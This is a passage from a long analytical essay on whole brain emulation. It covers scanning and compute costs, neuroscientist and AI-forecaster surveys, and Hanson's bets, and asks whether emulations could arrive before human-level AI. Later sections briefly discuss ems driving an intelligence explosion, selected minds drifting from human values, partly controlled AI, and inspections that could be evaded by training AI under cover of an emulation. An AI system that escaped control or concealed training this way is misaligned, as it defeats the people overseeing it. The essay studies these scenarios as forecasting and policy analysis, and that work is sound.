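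These rules are hard to measure because any microscope sharp enough to show all of a neuron's synapses destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot examine the same synapses before and after an animal learns something. The memo suggests growing human neurons from stem cells in dishes, stimulating each in a known way, waiting for a set time and then preserving it to examine its molecules. Each experiment would show how one type of neuron in a given state responds to a given input over a given time. Measurements would cost $30 to $100 each, plus equipment, so the total cost depends almost entirely on how many are needed.

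| Measurements | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One million | $100 million |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |
| Ten billion | $0.5–1 trillion |

Nobody knows which row is right. Scientists used about a hundred recordings to work out one classic rule, which describes how the timing of spikes changes a single type of synapse. But no one has tried to find all the rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has somewhere between a hundred and a thousand types. If there are a thousand types and each needs a thousand measurements, a million measurements would be enough. If the rules depend on the types of both neurons a synapse joins, there could be a million combinations, and a thousand measurements of each would cost at least $30 billion. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a brain.

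Researchers could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse and derive the rules from the simulation. A published simulation followed about 1,000 molecules in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a signal. Simulating ten seconds of the spine's activity took about 2,400 hours on a processor core. Learning takes minutes or hours and involves many more molecules, so the memo's estimate for each useful simulation is $20,000 to $2 million. Better algorithms could make simulations much cheaper. Unlike an experiment, which shows only the end state, a simulation shows every intermediate step.

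Functionalization may need to be done only once. If people differ mainly in their wiring, the same rules would work for everyone, with adjustments for genes, though each person emulated would still need their own scan. The rules have to be worked out before the first human scan, because technicians need to know which molecules to record. Scanning would destroy the brain, so they could not go back to record an important protein they had missed.

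### How many chips an em needs

The memo's computing estimate starts from a model in the 2025 report's data. The model divides each neuron into five compartments and describes the ion channels in each one, far less detail than the Roadmap allowed for at the same level. It updates everything 10,000 times for each second of brain activity, at a cost of 3.45 million operations per neuron and 80,000 per synapse:

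86 billion × 3.45 million + 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

An H100 can perform about 67 trillion operations of this kind per second, so the arithmetic would take about 200,000 chips. But these chips would spend most of their time waiting for data, because the program has to fetch the state of every synapse 10,000 times a second. The memo's estimate is therefore 400,000 to one million chips.

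Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9 percent of the synapse updates change nothing important. Between spikes, a synapse's state fades along a known mathematical curve. A better program could leave the synapse alone until the next spike and then calculate its state in a single step of about 100 operations. If neurons fire once a second on average, the total becomes:

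86 billion × 3.45 million + 170 trillion × 100 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

This is less than one-fortieth as much. The real reduction would be smaller, because chips handle scattered updates badly and nobody has tested the method across tens of thousands of them. Lasting plasticity, which the original model leaves out, would add computation. Using less precise numbers would roughly double the speed. Taking all this into account, the author estimates 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, which about 5,000 chips could handle.

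Memory then becomes the limit. The chips have to store the state of every synapse, even when it is idle. The memo's main text puts this at 3 to 5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Three petabytes would therefore need:

3,000,000 gigabytes / 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips

Five petabytes would need 62,500 chips, yet the memo gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000, with 20,000 as its central estimate. The appendix explains that the lower figures assume programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses, perhaps 50 to 90 percent, and shrink the data to one or two petabytes. No one has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such pruning. It would be especially risky for an em, since some of the person's memories might depend on weak synapses. Without pruning, about 40,000 chips would be near the bottom of the range.

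Chips with more memory would reduce the number needed. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one with 288 gigabytes, and about 10,400 of those could hold three petabytes. Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, but he uses the simplest kind of neuron model, so his agreement with the memo is weak evidence that 20,000 is right.

Practice is far behind these calculations. In the largest attempt so far, in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The researchers estimated the wiring from MRI scans, which are far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fraction of the synapses a real one has.

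### The price of an hour's thought

At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, and the 37,500 needed without pruning would cost $75,000. The memo compares the lower figure with a senior office worker who costs $200 an hour. An em running at human speed would be 200 times as expensive. At five times human speed, it would do five hours of work each hour, making it 40 times as expensive for the same amount of work.

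The em could not reach ten times human speed on this hardware. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. With 20,000 chips, each has to update 4.3 million neurons per step, which takes about 11 microseconds. Running at five times human speed allows 20 microseconds per step, but running at ten times allows only 10. Hanson's typical em, at 1,000 times human speed, would have a tenth of a microsecond per step, less time than a message takes to travel from one chip to another and back. His em economy therefore needs very different hardware or a much simpler model of the brain.

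Ems could become cheap to run later even if they would be expensive today. The price of computation has fallen tenfold about every 7.7 years, according to the trend Xu and Shulman used. If that continued, $40,000 of computing would cost $200 in about 18 years. An em that arrived in the late 2040s might then compete with human workers, if memory became cheaper as quickly as computation.

Competing with AI would be much harder, since AI would run on the same cheaper chips. At recent prices, a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an em that took several hours to write it would cost more than $100,000. The em's 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each. These comparisons ignore differences in quality, but no plausible difference would make up for a millionfold gap in cost on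 ordinary writing.

A smaller neural network could perhaps learn to imitate an em using much less computing power. One published estimate is that matching the brain's abilities takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second, hundreds of times fewer than the biophysical model needs. The network might imitate a few seconds of behaviour well, but learning how a person's beliefs change over years could require running the original em for years. If the network copied only the em's behaviour, it would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, like the language model trained on a diary.

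### A small field and a distant date

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and that including everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software would probably bring the total to no more than 5,000. They estimate spending specifically on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year; at $30 million a year, it would take the field a thousand years to spend $30 billion.

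Related research gets more money, but that funding is not secure. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a five-year, $150 million programme of 11 projects to develop tools for mapping brain connections. A change in the agency's priorities in early 2025 appears to have affected one of them, a $33 million effort led by Harvard to map part of the mouse hippocampus, though the technical work seems to be continuing.

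Schons thinks that a well-funded project could emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and writes that the costs could easily be ten times higher. He adds that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50, which could delay a human emulation until the late 2090s.

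Schons expects AI to speed up some stages greatly, but doubts that it can do the same for the whole process, which includes many steps of slow chemistry and physical handling. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. A generic model might be able to learn a job, but Hanson's em economy depends on copying skills that people already have, so it would have to come later than Schons's date.

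These dates are compatible with Hanson's expectation of ems within about a century. For ems to come first, conventional AI would have to stall for at least twenty years if Schons's optimistic date is right, and perhaps seventy if his late one is.

### What could change the estimates most

The number of kinds of molecules a scan must record could change its cost more than any foreseeable improvement in microscopes. Antibodies can mark four to six proteins per pass through the microscope, and researchers have reached about 20 by repeating the process. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. If it needed 200, at five per pass, the tissue would have to go through the microscopes 40 times, raising the 16,000 microscope-years to 640,000 and the $4 billion to $160 billion. Some of these passes may be avoidable, because software trained on LICONN's images learned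 to predict where certain synaptic proteins were from the shape of the tissue alone.

The number of measurements needed for the learning rules is even less certain, and estimates of their cost range from $100 million to $1 trillion. Estimates of the number of chips needed vary much less, from 10,000 to 62,500. That changes the hourly price about sixfold, a difference that six years of falling computing prices would offset if the past trend continued.

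More money would mainly make brain emulation arrive sooner. According to the memo, spending on the scale of AI investment, now hundreds of billions of dollars a year, would make a real difference but is unlikely before AGI. Even a much smaller budget could reduce the largest uncertainties. Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording the electrical behaviour of neurons in living mice, then using expansion microscopy to map the receptors on the same cells. This would show how few molecular labels are enough to predict what a synapse does. Schons estimates that a series of increasingly large studies of this kind, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, could establish what data are needed to emulate a mammal's brain before anyone pays to scan a whole one.

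## What surveys, forecasts and bets say about which comes first

Few people are expert in both brain emulation and AI. Neuroscientists have estimated when someone will emulate a brain, and AI forecasters have estimated when AI will match human professionals. Only a few polls and bets directly address which will happen first.

### When neuroscientists expect an emulation

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on how the brain physically stores memories, and the other 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. Participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The table gives the median answers.

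| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median neuroscientist expects a human emulation around 2125, about 30 years after the latest date Schons gives. The 2125 figure is approximate, because participants had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Someone who thought 2112 was the most likely year would have picked 2125.

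The survey defined an emulation strictly, as a copy that reproduces the internal causes of the original's behaviour so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their responses. Hanson would accept a much rougher copy if it could do a job, and such a copy might come sooner. But the dates are for the first human emulation at any price. If that emulation cost thousands of dollars an hour to run, the em economy would have to wait for cheaper computers.

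Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether a scan could capture what a person has learned, which Jones doubted when objecting to ems. They asked participants to imagine an animal's brain preserved perfectly with chemicals and cold. The median estimate was a 41 percent chance that the brain would still hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. But few answers were close to the median. They clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so neuroscientists seem to be split on the question.

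Participants gave a median probability of 40 percent that someone could in theory use a preserved brain to make an emulation with the original's memories, assuming researchers had recordings only from other members of the species. The median rose to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded the same animal's cells before preserving its brain. The lower figure is probably more relevant to human emulation, since nobody knows how to record most of the cells in a living person's brain.

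These answers fit poorly with the dates. The median participant was 90 percent confident of a human emulation by 2200, but only 62 percent confident that an accurate emulation was possible in theory, even with a complete map and recordings from the same brain. When they gave dates, some participants may have been thinking of other methods or of a looser kind of emulation, and several commented that the term "emulation" was ambiguous. Participants may also have assumed that emulation is possible when they gave dates, in which case the chance of a human emulation by 2125 is lower than 50 percent.

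Another weakness is the low response rate, which was 12 percent among the memory researchers and 7 percent among the conference contributors. The invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people joined because they were keen on emulation. Expertise in memory, brain preservation or neural modelling made no significant difference to respondents' estimates of the chance that memories could be decoded. That is mildly reassuring about the mix of respondents, but it also suggests that present knowledge does little to settle the question.

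### When forecasters expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AI dates from the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Panel members answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

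The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

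Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance of AGI by a given year, one has to multiply by 80 percent:

chance by 2039 = 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
chance by 2065 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

Overall, then, the experts' even-odds date falls between 2050 and 2065, in the late 2050s if the chance rises steadily between those years.

This definition is demanding, and a system could disrupt most office work without meeting it. The first ems would also fail its cost test, according to the 2026 memo's estimates.

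Forecast dates for AI can differ by decades depending on how AI is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The researchers' median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. A year earlier, the two medians were 2060 and 2164.

The neuroscientists' 2125 is more fairly compared with 2047 than with 2116, because they were also predicting when something would first exist, and employers would take time to adopt ems as well. Measured against 2047, emulation is 78 years behind, whereas measured against 2116 the two technologies look almost level.

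### Polls about the order

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the results of an informal questionnaire from a January 2011 conference on machine intelligence in Oxford. Thirty-two people answered a question about how similar the first human-level machine would be to a human brain. Eight thought it would most likely be a whole brain emulation, twelve chose a machine substantially inspired by biology, and twelve chose a completely artificial one.

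Those numbers are too small to distinguish the result from an even split. Respondents also chose only the most likely option, so the poll does not show how much chance they gave the others. Someone who thought emulation had a 30 percent chance and someone who thought it impossible could both have chosen "completely artificial". Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the group was self-selected and that the results deserve "a large grain of salt". But the poll shows that in 2011, a sizeable minority of people interested in the subject still expected emulation to come first.

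A smaller group discussed the order later that year at a two-day workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The participants thought neuromorphic AI would probably come before emulation, according to a short report from the Singularity Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how their opinions were collected. Readers debated it on LessWrong in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*.

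One reader did not see why neuromorphic AI should come first. The reader argued that researchers who can model single neurons may be no closer to building an intelligent system from them than engineers with transistors are to building ordinary AI. Another replied that neurons, unlike transistors, evolved to produce intelligence, and that the brain is an example of how to connect them.

The 2025 survey by Caviola and Saad is the most recent of these polls. Its 67 participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Participants divided 100 percent among four possibilities for the first computer system with subjective experience.

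| First digital mind | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning system | 50% | 47.1% |
| Brain simulation | 15% | 18.0% |
| Another type, such as neuromorphic | 10% | 12.2% |
| None will ever exist | 20% | 24.5% |

If we set aside the chance that no digital mind ever exists, the mean estimates give brain simulations about a 23 percent chance of being first. This supports Hanson less than it seems to, because the survey asked about consciousness and not about work. Suppose AI does nearly every job by 2040 without being conscious, and someone completes a conscious emulation in 2090. The emulation would be the first digital mind, but it would come 50 years too late for Hanson's economic transition.

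Many participants seem to have thought something like this. Eighty-nine percent thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, and some wrote that emulations would probably come in the distant future, after AGI, or both. One commented that an emulation would be first only if attempts to make conscious machine learning systems stalled. This group would therefore probably put the chance that an emulation will be the first system able to do most human jobs well below 15 percent.

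Participants explained their low estimates mostly by pointing out that companies already build and sell machine learning systems, while large brain simulation projects have missed their goals. One participant cited part of the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. Others thought raising money for such projects would become harder now that investors could put it into commercial AI.

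### Hanson's bets

Hanson and Joshua Fox have bet on which kind of AGI will dominate first, on terms Hanson published on his blog. The bet is settled when non-biological minds of at least human level routinely control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. Hanson wins if ems or systems derived from them control most of the non-biological share at that point, and Fox wins if other AI does. The loser pays what $3,000 invested in a broad stock market fund on the day of the bet is then worth. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense by then.

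They also agreed on how to settle the bet if the winning technology is only partly based on brains. The outcome would depend on whether it is closer to a copy of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to the kind of general algorithm that appears in AI journals. Neuromorphic AI that borrowed a few principles from the brain would probably count for Fox.

Under these terms, a bettor can win even if his technology arrives second. For example, Hanson would win if expensive AI reached human level in 2050 but cheap ems overtook it before machines controlled most computing power. This makes the bet a closer test of which technology would transform the economy than a simple race would be.

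Hanson justified his side by comparing minds with bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, which have adapted to their surroundings in so many ways that people rarely find it worthwhile to redesign them from scratch. The world economy has also adapted to many details of human minds, so he expected machines that inherited those details wholesale to have a strong advantage over machines whose designers had to reinvent them. Language models, which pick up much of that detail from text, have since weakened this argument.

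The two men bet at even odds. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would accept those odds if he thought he was at least as likely to win as to lose. But Hanson wrote that the main benefit of more people making such bets would be discovering the market odds, and he asked readers which side they would take and at what price.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have since forecast the outcome of a similar bet. Barnett asked them, in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, whether ems would come before de novo AGI. The combined forecast of 71 users gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning at a time when the question's page carried news from September 2024.

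That is the most direct published estimate of which will come first, but it comes from a small group of volunteers who may have to wait decades to find out whether they were right. It is also hard to tell whether a forecast as low as 3 percent reflects careful thought, because a forecaster who thinks the true chance is one in a thousand loses very little in score by entering one in a hundred. Even so, the forecast is far below 50 percent.

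### Combining two sets of dates

Separate forecasts for AI and emulation can be combined to estimate the chance that emulation comes first. The following numbers are invented to show the method.

| Period | Human-level AI arrives | Human emulation arrives |
|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 60% | 0% |
| 2035–2050 | 20% | 5% |
| 2050–2100 | 15% | 35% |
| After 2100 or never | 5% | 60% |

We assume for now that the two dates are independent, so learning one would tell us nothing about the other. If both technologies arrive in the same period, we give each an even chance of being first.

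1. Emulation has a 5 percent chance of arriving between 2035 and 2050. It is first if AI arrives after 2050, which has a 20 percent chance, and in half of the cases where AI arrives in the same period, which adds 10 percent. The result is 5% × 30% = 1.5%.
2. Emulation has a 35 percent chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100. AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving later, and half of its 15 percent chance of arriving in the same period adds 7.5 percent. The result is 35% × 12.5% = 4.4%.
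3. In the last period, half of AI's 5 percent gives 60% × 2.5% = 1.5%.

The total is about 7 percent. Most of it comes from the second half of the century, when emulation has become fairly likely and there is still some chance that AI has not arrived.

The result depends much more on AI arriving late than on emulation arriving early. If we double the chance that emulation arrives between 2035 and 2050, from 5 to 10 percent, and lower its chance in the last period to match, the total rises only to about 9 percent. If we instead double the chance that AI arrives in each of the two periods after 2050, to 30 and 10 percent, the total rises to 14 percent.

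The next table applies the same method to the two surveys, using the AI panel's experts for AGI and the neuroscientists for emulation. It interpolates linearly between their dates and, for simplicity, sets the chance of an emulation before 2050 to zero.

| Period | AGI arrives | Human emulation arrives |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 40% | 0% |
| 2050–2075 | 26% | 10% |
| 2075–2100 | 14% | 20% |
| After 2100 or never | 20% | 70% |

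If the two arrival dates are independent and ties are split evenly, emulation comes first about 17 percent of the time. But 7 of those 17 percentage points come from the last row, where neither technology has arrived by 2100 and one or both may never arrive. The chance that emulation arrives this century and comes first is about 10 percent.

That is several times the Metaculus forecast, mainly because the panel's experts see a 60 percent chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2050. Their demanding definition of AGI explains some of this. Their caution about the pace of progress may also contribute, and events during the survey already made that caution look excessive.

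### When one date affects the other

In reality the dates are not independent, mainly because advanced AI could speed up emulation research. Caviola and Saad note that this may shorten emulation's otherwise long timelines. Emulation could then arrive much sooner without being any more likely to arrive first. If human-level AI arrives in 2035 and helps scientists emulate a person by 2045, emulation will have come decades earlier than the neuroscientists forecast, but still ten years after AI.

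Which comes first depends on when emulation would arrive without help from human-level AI. Suppose much of the emulation forecast in the invented example depends on such help, and without it the chances for the four periods would be 0, 1, 15 and 84 percent. The chance that emulation comes first then falls from 7 to about 4 percent, and half of that remainder comes from evenly splitting the cases in which neither has arrived by 2100.

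Help from AI below human level improves emulation's chances of being first. But the more emulation research such AI can do, the closer it probably is to human level itself.

Progress on emulation can also bring AI forward, as Bostrom expected it to do through neuromorphic AI. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a similar argument about partial emulations. If so, a forecaster who expects emulation sooner because of a breakthrough in brain scanning or modelling should also expect AI somewhat sooner. The expected gap between the two would then narrow by less than the change in emulation's date.

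War or a long economic depression could delay both technologies by cutting the supply of computer chips and laboratory budgets at the same time. Suppose that in the invented example, AI takes until after 2100 only after such a disruption, and that emulation is then equally late. Emulation's chance of being first falls from 7 to about 6 percent, because it can no longer arrive while AI is stalled. If neither technology ever arrives in those cases, the chance falls to about 4 percent.

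Emulation's chance of coming first rises most if an obstacle stops only AI, such as a lasting ban or a technical problem that more computing power cannot solve. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such an obstacle delays AI until after 2100, while emulation's dates stay the same. If that happens, emulation has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and therefore coming first. If each is equally likely to come first in the remaining 60 percent of cases, emulation's total chance of coming first is 70 percent.

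chance that emulation is first = 10% × 70% + 90% × 7.4% ≈ 14%

A one-in-ten chance of this obstacle alone nearly doubles the original estimate. None of the surveys had a separate question about it, so their overall dates may hide large disagreements about whether governments would stop AI and for how long.

### A short track record

Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts to learn from, whereas rain forecasters learn within a day whether they were right and can adjust. They also found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Emulation forecasting has the same problem, and far fewer people do it.

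A few related predictions can already be compared with results. The Oxford participants of 2011 also gave a median estimate of 64.5 percent that IBM's computer Watson would beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the following month, and Watson won. In spring 2026, the AI panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later, while the survey was still running, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

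Hanson has also made bets about AI that could be settled sooner, including one that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question about that bet gave Hanson a 1 percent chance of winning.

These cases are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and none tests a forecast about brains. But they suggest that the AI dates in the combined calculation are more likely to be too late than too early, which would make the 17 percent too high.

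The neuroscientists' dates will be harder to check. Their earliest prediction is an emulated worm, with even odds by 2045, but people may disagree about whether a worm has been emulated, just as they argued over whether Eon Systems had uploaded a fly. The AI panel's figures put the chance of AGI arriving by 2045 at roughly one in three.

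## What emulations would change if they came first, came second, or came during a halt to AI

An emulation that arrived before human-level AI would not have to compete with it for work at first. One that arrived afterwards would have to do something that AI could not do more cheaply. In a third case, someone completes an emulation while governments have halted AI development. The second and third cases matter even to people who are sure that emulations will not come first.

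### How long an em era would last

Some readers of *The Age of Em* accept that ems could come first but think conventional AI would follow within hours, making the em era too short to be worth studying. The online essay *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicts that something more productive will replace ems almost as soon as they exist, and dismisses an em economy as science fiction.

Hanson's answer is the model that ties AI progress to economic growth. He reasons that most growth today comes from innovation, so each time the economy doubles, AI should advance by about as much as it did during earlier doublings. The number of doublings left is then

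doublings left = years of AI work left at the old pace / 15

If ems arrive halfway through three centuries of work, this estimate gives an em era of ten economic doublings, or ten months if the economy doubles monthly. Because ems think so fast, Hanson expects a typical em to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling, so the era would last at least ten subjective centuries.

Critics reply that an em economy could pour resources into AI research. In Hanson's version of their argument, a thousand researchers of average quality work on AI today. Ems could replace them with a million copies of top researchers, each a hundred times as good as the average and running a million times as fast:

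(1,000,000 / 1,000) × 100 × 1,000,000 = 10¹¹

Three centuries of work would then take a tenth of a second.

Hanson's main reply is that this project would need the resources of a trillion ordinary ems, because running one em a million times as fast costs at least as much as running a million ems at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford it, and that growth would itself take an em era. He adds that the same methods would speed up most other fields, and that most useful innovation happens outside formal research. Where people have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress has risen roughly with the square root of their number.

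Even if the square root applied to the whole hundred-billion-fold increase, AI research would still go about 300,000 times as fast, and three centuries would shrink to about eight hours. Hanson's reply therefore depends mostly on cost, where the engineering estimates support him. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. That entire stock could run about 2,000 ems, at up to roughly five times human speed.

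Hanson also considered two smaller adjustments. Researchers could inspect an em's circuits and experiment on them. Hanson thought this would speed up AI by less than a factor of two, because evolved brains are so tangled. Even a factor of two would leave five doublings. The second adjustment increases the number of doublings, because some of the growth in an em economy comes from building more ems, which adds nothing to innovation. If half of the growth came from this, ten steps of innovation would take twenty doublings.

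The amount of AI work left when ems arrive matters much more than either adjustment.

| AI work left at the old pace | Doublings left | Time if the economy doubles monthly | Time as ems experience it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 10 | 10 months | 1,000 years |
| 50 years | 3.3 | 100 days | 330 years |
| 15 years | 1 | 1 month | 100 years |
| 5 years | 0.33 | 10 days | 33 years |

With five years of work left, the em era lasts ten days. That is long enough for an em to experience most of a career, but it leaves human governments almost no time to respond.

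Ten days may be an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that the economy is doubling monthly from the start. If the first ems cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run, they would do very little of the world's work and barely affect economic growth. The remaining five years of AI work would then take about five years, and human-level AI would arrive before ems became cheap, so there would be no em era. Hanson's case for a long era therefore depends on AI being many decades from human level when ems arrive, which is hard to believe given AI progress since 2012.

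### Ems that build better ems

Ems might also end their own era by producing minds smarter than themselves. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, describes how this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of minds creates a more capable one. If computing power were abundant, ems could multiply extremely fast and think faster than humans while they worked on their successors.

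Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, suggested how ems might do this without understanding the brain. The brain is messy and wasn't designed to be easy to improve, but evolution improved it through trial and error. Researchers could do the same with ems by varying their biology or their education. When a variation worked, they could copy the improved em onto all the available hardware at once.

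The speed of this process depends partly on how long it takes to test a variation. Nobody can tell within a few seconds whether a changed mind has become a better scientist. If each test takes a subjective year, it lasts about ten weeks of real time at five times human speed and under nine hours at a thousand times. Most random changes to a brain would make it worse, so the search would produce many damaged minds. Researchers who selected only for intelligence might end up with minds that no longer shared the original person's values.

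The supply of chips also matters. If computers are the last of the three technologies to be ready, there will be only a few ems at first, and an explosion would have to wait for more hardware. If neuron models are last, the chips may already exist in large numbers, and the first working em could have a huge number of copies within days. The memo projects the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, which would still run only about 5,000 ems. An explosion soon after the first em therefore looks unlikely, unless a much simpler brain model works.

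### If advanced AI comes first

Advanced AI could bring the first brain emulation forward by decades. The memo estimates by how much, assuming that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, does all the analysis and design. The physical work then determines how long the project takes, and most of it has to be done in sequence.

| Step | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron experiments | Growing neurons, finding the rules by which they change, and checking the rules on a new batch | 3–12 months |
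| Mouse test | Scanning and emulating at least one mouse, then comparing its behaviour with the original's | 2–4 months |
| Human scan | Preserving a brain, imaging it and reconstructing its wiring | 2–4 months |

Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature, and a cleverer experimenter can't shorten that. Two batches might be enough if the AI can replace most of the experiments with simulations of molecules. Otherwise the work would probably take three or four. The mouse test has to wait until the rules are known, since there would be no point in testing a mouse emulation that ran on the wrong ones. The human scan has to wait until after the mouse test, because technicians can scan each brain only once.

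The three steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic estimate and says the whole process could easily take more than a year. To meet the optimistic schedule, a team would need about $10 billion of equipment, and everything would have to work on the first attempt. A careful team might also want to test the method on monkeys before trying it on a person, which would take longer.

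Equipment could cause a further delay. Finishing the scan in three months instead of a year would take about 64,000 microscopes instead of 16,000. According to the memo, microscope assembly would be easy to expand, and the limit would probably be the supply of cameras, lasers and precision stages. Factories could make these parts during the neuron experiments, but only if someone ordered them before knowing whether the experiments would succeed.

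A superintelligent AI might try to scan a brain without slicing it. The memo's author doubts that it could, because it would have to extract petabytes of information from about 1.2 litres of tissue at a resolution of 15 nanometres. Functional MRI can scan a living brain, but it resolves details of about 100 micrometres, which is more than 6,000 times too coarse. Two-photon microscopes can resolve about one micrometre, but only to a depth of about a millimetre. X-rays can image preserved tissue at under 40 nanometres without slicing it, but so far only in samples tens of micrometres across. At the present speed, scanning a human brain this way would take millions of years.

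These comparisons show that existing instruments are inadequate, but they don't rule out a better one. The author admits they haven't thought hard about alternatives such as tiny robots. If one of them worked, the lag could be shorter than six months.

There are also reasons to expect a longer lag. AI that merely matched human professionals would speed up the work less than a superintelligence would. The project would also start only when someone decided to spend billions of dollars on an em, which might seem less urgent once AI could do most jobs. Still, an em that came five or ten years after advanced AI could arrive long before 2125, the neuroscientists' median date.

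### What ems could do that AI could not

If ems came after AI, they would probably never produce the economy Hanson describes. They would cost far more per hour than AI doing the same work, and according to the memo, they would also inherit the brain's inefficiency at abstract thought. Evolution had to work with slow chemistry and nerve fibres, and much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with office work. Training a smaller network to imitate an em would save computing power, but the network would still imitate a human way of thinking, a constraint that engineers training AI for a job do not have.

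For ems to stay competitive, AI progress would also have to stop at a level where AI could help build an em but was no better than a human at the jobs the em was meant to do. Without a halt, the author sees no reason for AI to stall at that level.

That leaves tasks for which people want a human. One proposal is to copy people whom everyone trusts and have them supervise AI during a dangerous period. The author objects that biological humans could do this at a small fraction of the cost, and that an em would not be much faster. A person would have to die, at least temporarily, to become an em, and errors in the model might produce someone who was in effect drunk or insane. Researchers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person's head, so the author doubts that even a perfect copy would be easier to trust than a language model, especially in an em's strange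 circumstances.

A second proposal is for AI developers to study an em as a working example of human values. The author replies that language models have already learned much about human values from text, and that researchers can interview living people without slicing their brains. The most valuable thing to learn might be what people would want after decades of careful thought, but this is also the hardest to learn from an em, because small errors in its learning rules would accumulate over that time.

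These arguments cover only the transition to advanced AI, not whether ems would have moral status. People who want to live on as ems would have reason to build them no matter what AI could do, and might happily pay for it.

The memo received little scrutiny on LessWrong. Seth Herd, one of the few commenters, agreed that emulation was unlikely to reduce the risks from AGI and was a bad use of time or money. He also said that almost nobody was reading the memo.

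Salamon mentions a plan in which ems come second, after the first useful AI but before superintelligence. People would build a limited AI that they could partly control, and use it to produce ems. The ems would then design the more advanced AI. The limited AI would have to be capable enough to do years of neuroscience and still be safe to use. Every other developer would also have to wait while the ems were built, which few would be likely to do without a halt.

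### The case for ems during a halt

If governments decided that further AI development was too dangerous and agreed to stop it, but let other research continue, emulations would lose their main competitor and have more time to arrive. The memo describes this as the best case for investing in emulation.

An agreement to halt AI by limiting large computing clusters would also stop brain emulations unless it made an exception for them, because each emulation uses tens of thousands of advanced chips. With an exception, inspectors would have to check that a cluster said to be running an emulation was not training a new AI model.

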